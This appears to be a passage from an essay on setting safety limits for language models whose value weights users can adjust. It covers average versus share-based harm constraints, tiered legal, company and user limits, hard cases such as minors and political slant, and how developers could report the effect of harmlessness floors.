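Averaging over different prompts can hide even more. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) proved in *Beyond Average Safety* that a limit of μ on average damage allows damage to exceed a threshold τ in a share α of cases whenever ατ is less than μ. For example, if the limit is 0.1 and damage above 1 is unacceptable, 9% of cases could each have 1.1 units of damage, and the average would still be 0.099 if the rest had none.

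More careful testing of the average doesn't solve this. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add an exam to Safe RLHF. They set some prompts aside, train a model on the others, and score its responses to the reserved prompts. From these scores they calculate

upper limit = average cost + t × (standard deviation / √number of responses),

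where t depends on how much confidence they want. If the upper limit is above zero, the program rejects the model and reports that it found no solution. This is a real improvement over Safe RLHF, which doesn't check whether a model that met the limit in training also meets it on new prompts.

But a model can pass this test even if one response in twenty is badly harmful. If its cost is −0.6 on 95% of its responses and +6 on the other 5%, its average cost is −0.27. With 1,000 test responses, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about −0.2, which is still below zero. Chittepu and colleagues also train their cost model only on comparisons, without the extra terms that Safe RLHF used to push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. Their guarantee is therefore precise, but the zero point of its scale is partly arbitrary.

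Entesari and Fazlyab instead limit how many cases may go wrong. Their method protects a model's existing safety while someone fine-tunes it for another task. For each recorded safe answer, it measures the damage d, which is how much the fine-tuning has reduced the log-probability of that answer. At most 5% of the answers may have damage above 0.1. A simple count of violations would give training no gradient to follow, so the method scores each answer as

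max(1 + 10(d − 0.1), 0)

and keeps the average score at or below 0.05. An undamaged answer scores 0, one exactly at the limit scores 1, and one with damage of 0.3 scores 3. Since each violation scores more than 1, an average of 0.05 means that fewer than 5% of the answers can be violations. Severe damage also uses up more of the allowance than slight damage does.

The program changes an ordinary training step only if the step would bring the model too close to the limit, and then makes the smallest change that avoids this. Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on three open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, with harmful examples making up half of the fine-tuning data in the main test. They report that it consistently outperformed earlier defenses. The guarantee is exact only if the program measures all the safety examples at each step. In practice it uses small samples, and a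 safety margin can make up for some of the resulting error. The guarantee also applies to the probability of recorded safe answers, not to the harm in whatever the model writes next.

A model with adjustable weights would need a limit on the share of harmful answers at every setting. If 5% of users choose extreme weights and all of them get harmful answers, the model can still meet an overall limit of 5%. Testing each region of weights separately would catch this but require many more tests. For the worst harms, even a small permitted share is too much, since one harmful answer in a thousand means a thousand in every million. Each finished answer must then be checked as well.

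### Law, company policy and personal choice

None of these methods determines which attributes need limits. Kirk and colleagues propose sorting limits into three tiers, and no lower tier may override a higher one:

- **Law** forbids personalizing a model to produce severely harmful content, such as child abuse material or incitement to genocide.
- **Organizational policy** covers behavior that is legal but risky or disputed, and each organization sets its own rules.
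- **Personal choice** covers the rest, including reading level and style, which pose little risk to others.

Each tier works within the limits set by the tiers above it. A company can't allow content that the law prohibits, but it can add stricter limits, and the user's weights then determine which of the remaining answers the model gives.

Legal limits mostly apply to what a model produces, regardless of the weights. The 1948 Genocide Convention, for example, requires states to punish direct and public incitement to genocide. Laws also differ between countries. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany, but US law generally protects it as free speech. A company that serves both countries can apply each country's law to users there or apply the stricter law everywhere. Applying the stricter law everywhere gives one legislature influence over people who never voted for it.

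Saving a user's weights can raise a legal question, because a high weight on sanctity, or on a party's favorite causes, may reveal the user's religion or politics. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids processing data that reveal either, unless the person explicitly consents or another exception applies. Kirk and colleagues mention the regulation as a possible obstacle to personalized models that collect a lot of data about people. A service can reduce the problem by storing sensitive weights only on the user's device.

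One weakness of putting law at the top is that some laws are bad. If a government made it a crime to criticize its leader, the rule that lower tiers can't override law would require the model to comply. Kirk and colleagues count international human rights frameworks among the legal bounds, which gives a company some grounds to object, but a company that wants to keep operating in the country may not object.

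### Four hard cases

**Harm to third parties.** Limits that protect third parties are the easiest to justify, because the person who sets the weights isn't the one who gets hurt. Kirk and colleagues cite the philosopher John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to do as they choose as long as they don't harm others. One of their examples is a user who adapts a model to produce misogynistic comments and posts them on forums. But the same text can be harmless in one place and harmful in another. An insult written for a video game villain is harmless in the game, but nothing in the text shows whether the user will also send it to an ex-girlfriend. For toxic language, a sensible limit would therefore permit higher weights for particular uses and set a lower maximum for everyone else. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous wherever they end up, so every answer needs to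 meet a minimum safety standard, even for users with special permission.

**Minors.** The three tiers sort limits by who sets them and don't separate adults from children. The argument for personal choice depends on people being able to judge what suits them and accept the consequences, so it is weaker for a 13-year-old. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age in ways that distort behavior and are likely to cause significant harm. A companion app that let children turn up affection and then used their attachment to keep them talking could fall under that ban, while a slider for reading level clearly wouldn't. For cases in between, companies have to set stricter ranges for children, and parents or schools can narrow them further. These limits work only if the company knows a user's age, and finding out may require collecting the kind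 of personal data that Kirk and colleagues worry about.

**Factual accuracy.** Most false statements are legal, apart from special cases such as fraud and defamation, so setting a floor on accuracy falls mainly to organizations. The floor should apply only to what the model presents as true, because people sometimes want errors, for instance from a character in a novel who is wrong about everything. It also needs to hold whatever the other settings are, because a user who turns up warmth isn't asking for wrong answers. A developer could maximize warmth subject to a limit on lost accuracy, much as MOPO protects its secondary attributes. The warm models in the warmth study would have failed a limit of two percentage points. The limit would have to apply separately to conversations in which users are sad or state a false belief, because the losses were larger there.

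**Political slant.** Kirk and colleagues let each organization decide how far users can shift a model's politics. One developer might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values, and another might allow only centrist positions. Leaving the choice to developers is reasonable if people can easily switch between models, but less so if most people use one of a few assistants. A centrist limit is also a political choice, since views that are moderate in one country or decade can be extreme in another. At a minimum, limits should treat opposing values alike. If users can raise the weight on liberty to 0.6 but equality only to 0.3, the developer has taken a side. Outsiders can easily detect unequal ranges like these, though equal ranges don't guarantee neutrality, because the scores may still reflect one side's idea of liberty. Slanted answers should also meet the same minimum standard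 of accuracy as other answers, so that someone who asks for the socialist case for rent control doesn't get invented statistics.

### Whether limits bring back the developer's values

If developers can add floors and restrict ranges wherever they see a risk, adjustable weights may offer very little choice. In the shed example, a harmlessness floor of 8 leaves two answers, and each user's weights determine which one they get. Raising the floor to 8.5 leaves only the refusal, so every user gets the same answer whatever their weights. The developer would then have settled the trade-off between caution and usefulness for everyone, as in ordinary training.

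The objection is valid for broad limits, but it doesn't justify having none. The neighbor with the shed can't set the weights, so without a floor, the user decides how much risk the neighbor bears, whatever the neighbor prefers. A system without limits therefore favors the people who use it over the people its answers affect, which is hard to see as neutral between their values.

The same reasoning gives little support to limits on matters that affect only the user. It can justify a floor that blocks burglary instructions, but not one that blocks blunt feedback on a user's own poem because the developer prefers a gentle tone. Limits are harder to judge when the user might be harmed. Someone who wants frank information about fasting may be planning a religious observance or may have an eating disorder, and the weights don't show which. In such cases a warning or a safer default respects adults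 more than a fixed floor does, though a service may reasonably set a floor for children.

Even a narrow limit depends on the developer's judgment about what counts as harm. Womick and colleagues found that people who agree about protecting victims can disagree about who is vulnerable, so a harmlessness floor will sometimes enforce one side's view in a political dispute. Developers can't avoid this entirely, but they can report how often each limit changes the model's answer.

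Without a floor, the model answers the shed question with instructions for anyone whose weight on harmlessness is below 0.82. A floor of 8 changes the answer for all of those users. The same floor doesn't change the answer to the suitcase question at any weight, because both answers score at least 9 for harmlessness. A developer could publish the share of answers that the floor changes in a large set of dangerous questions and in a large set of ordinary ones. A floor that changes most answers to dangerous questions and almost none to ordinary ones is working as a safety limit. If it also changes a large share of ordinary answers, either the scorer is faulty or the developer is using the floor to enforce a preference.
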